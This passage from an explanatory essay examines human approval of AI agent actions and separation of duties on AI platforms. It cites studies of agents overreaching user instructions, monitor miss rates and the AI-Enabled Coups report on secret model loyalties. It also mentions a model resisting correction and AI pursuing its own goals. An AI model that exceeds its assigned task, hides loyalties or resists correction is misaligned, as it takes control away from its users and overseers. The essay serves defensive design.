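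Other studies found similar but less extreme results. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers accepted 55 percent of the bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background wrote their own standing rules for an agent, and mostly told it to ask them each time. Under those rules, 148 actions that went beyond the assigned task still ran, and a person had approved 133 of them.

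If honest administrators accepted bad requests as often as Hossain's volunteers did, the yearly risk in the model would be 10.8 percent. If they accepted them as often as Anthropic's testers did, it would be 16.0 percent, barely lower than with no second person. A colleague who receives one request a month to export model weights should reject a much larger share of bad requests than someone clicking through commands, but an administrator who approves forty routine changes a day may not.

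### What makes approvers more careful

In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, asking reviewers to focus on security helped a great deal. Among developers given that instruction, 46 percent found the leaked data and 61 percent found the weak password protection. Adding a checklist brought no further improvement, even when its items matched the planted flaws. An approval screen could apply this finding by showing the approver one direct question, such as whether the edit lets the chatbot discuss a topic it previously refused.

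Approvers also need to see what the action will do. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens. The first showed a short description, the second added the exact details of the command, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third but connected them in a sentence about their combined effect, for example that the file about to be sent out contained data the user had said to keep private. People accepted 55.0 percent of bad requests with the short description, 32.5 percent with the log, and 24.2 percent with the connecting sentence. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, so most of the demonstrated benefit came from showing people more relevant facts.

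When volunteers were this careful, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and they accepted 85.8 percent of legitimate requests instead of 91.7 percent. Half a minute is a short delay for a change that affects every customer.

Poor approval prompts can lead people to stop requiring approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. It recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

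Asking people for approval less often should help, but a company can't assume that they will use the time saved to read more closely. In Yan's study, standing rules cut the number of prompts per participant from 18 to about 11, yet participants with these rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than those who judged every action. The two groups' screens differed in other ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused this.

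People may review a whole plan more carefully than individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of its individual commands. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, but they are evidently reading them. An administrator's plan could show the complete change to the insurer's guardrail, with the old and new rules side by side. Once the plan was approved, the platform would have to make exactly that change and nothing else.

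A company can also measure its approvers as Anthropic measured its testers. The security team could occasionally send an administrator a harmless imitation of a bad request and record whether the administrator approves it. The measured approval rate would replace the invented one-half in the model, and knowing that a request might be a test would give approvers a reason to read it.

### What approval costs, and how to pay less

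Reviewers take longer over sensitive changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) compared changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects. The median review time for security-related changes was longer than for other changes by about 16 hours for Devin, five for Copilot and three for Claude Code. Some of that time went into useful discussion, but a company with an urgent fix would still have to wait.

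Reviewing also takes staff time. If an insurer's administrators made 200 changes a week and a proper review took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take 33 hours, nearly a full-time job. If ten of those changes were dangerous and only they needed a second person, the reviews would take less than two hours.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes a general trade-off between reducing approval fatigue and maintaining security. Granting permission for a whole session spares people repeated prompts but lets an attacker do more. The survey favours screening by risk, in which software approves safe actions and people judge the rest.

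Broadly, Anthropic's auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit those in its own project without a check. Riskier actions go to a model that receives the user's messages and the proposed command but not the agent's explanation, so that explanation can't influence the decision. In Anthropic's early tests, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, often because it treated a vague request as consent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

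On an AI platform, simple rules could approve many safe actions without a model, such as reading settings, tightening a filter and restoring the last approved prompt. Loosening a filter, exporting weights, stopping logs and creating administrators would need a second person's approval, and so should changes to this list. He and colleagues also advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, which is better than letting tired reviewers decide case by case.

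Outages are the most serious objection to requiring a second approver. Suppose a bad setting takes the chatbot down at midnight, and each colleague has an even chance of answering the phone. The chance that somebody answers is 97 percent with five possible approvers (1 − 0.5⁵), but only 50 percent with one. Emergency access solves this, but in the model it adds 1.6 percentage points of risk a year.

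Google's experience suggests that restricting administrators can also prevent outages, many of which begin with somebody's mistake. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a Google programme aimed at both mistakes and malicious insiders. Every change to a live system had to come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through audited emergency access. In the slides, published by USENIX, a computing association, Google estimates that the programme could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages it was meant to address, with expected savings well above the cost of adoption. These are Google's own estimates, and the company already had much of the necessary automation. Google acknowledges that the approach requires extensive automation, new interfaces and a reliable approval system. A small company would have to buy these or do without them.

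Logged emergency access with a review the next morning works well for changes that someone can reverse, but poorly for copying weights, which nobody can undo. It is hard to think of an outage that an engineer could fix only by sending the weights outside the company, so the emergency route can exclude exports with little inconvenience to the people on call.

In a team of two or three, a two-person rule can leave nobody able to approve a request when one person is on holiday. The team could name an approver at a supplier or in another department, who may know little about chatbots but can telephone to confirm that the request is real. It could also delay any loosening of a safeguard by 24 hours and notify everyone immediately. The delay gives colleagues time to object without requiring anyone to be available at a particular moment, but it doesn't help if they ignore the notice.

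### When the order comes from the top

All of this assumes that an honest approver feels free to refuse. If both administrators report to the same director and the director wants the change, the platform will record two approvals for what was really the director's decision. In the model, this is a shared failure, because the director influences both administrators at once. Reading the request carefully doesn't help when an approver already understands it but is afraid of losing their job if they refuse.

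The approvers should therefore answer to different people. The insurer could require its compliance department to approve any loosening of a guardrail, and give the head of the chatbot team no say over compliance staff's pay or dismissal. The two departments would still share a chief executive, so the most powerful actions would need an approver who reports to the board or works for another organisation. California protects certain employees who report violations, which gives some approvers another way to resist pressure, but only once it has begun.

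Leaving executives with some power makes sense because they are legally responsible for the company, and because an approver can also misuse their position by blocking every decision they dislike. A reasonable arrangement would let an executive overrule a refusal openly, with written reasons sent to the board, while the platform still requires credentials the executive doesn't hold.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, takes this concern much further. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that he studies how people might use AI to seize power. Leaders who attempted this in the past needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse. Large organisations had a crude separation of duties because no leader could do all the work. AI systems that can replace those people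 would remove that separation.

The report describes three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to the leader. Someone could train a secret loyalty into models that other institutions then adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself. The secret loyalty is closest to the incidents so far, since it would require unsupervised control over a model's training or instructions. One engineer changing Grok's prompt is only remotely similar to a coup, but both depend on a platform where one person can act in the organisation's name without anyone else's approval.

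Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose spreading control over how the most capable models behave. Developers would adopt rules under which models refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own leaders, take power illegitimately. They would publish those rules, have models audited for hidden loyalties, and secure the models against tampering. Several institutions would have access to advanced capabilities, so that no small group held them alone.

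The last proposal conflicts with the usual advice to limit access. The Mythos case shows that access restricted to approved organisations can leak through one contractor, and each new institution with a powerful model adds people whom a thief could target. Letting more institutions use a model under supervision, while only a few hold its weights, would reduce the conflict, but whoever holds the weights could cut the others off.

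A model trained to refuse its own developer could also resist legitimate correction. If the rule against seizing power is badly written, the company must be able to change it. Separating duties partly addresses this problem by letting one authorised person stop the model at any time, but requiring approval from people outside the leadership to change whom it obeys. This works only if ordinary access controls enforce the arrangement instead of the model, because a faulty model might misjudge who counts as legitimate.

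The scenario is also speculative. No one has carried out such a coup, and a leader would still need institutions and the public to go along with it. A plotter who replaced the people who might refuse would also have few people left to check the AI systems, which might then pursue goals of their own. That risk could deter a cautious leader, but it makes an attempt by a reckless one more dangerous for everyone else.

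The case for the less burdensome proposals doesn't depend on how likely a coup is, because independent audits of training and approval for changes to a model's core instructions also guard against a disgruntled engineer or a thief with a stolen token. Giving several institutions access to the most capable models is harder to justify on those grounds, so the case for it depends much more on how plausible one finds a coup.
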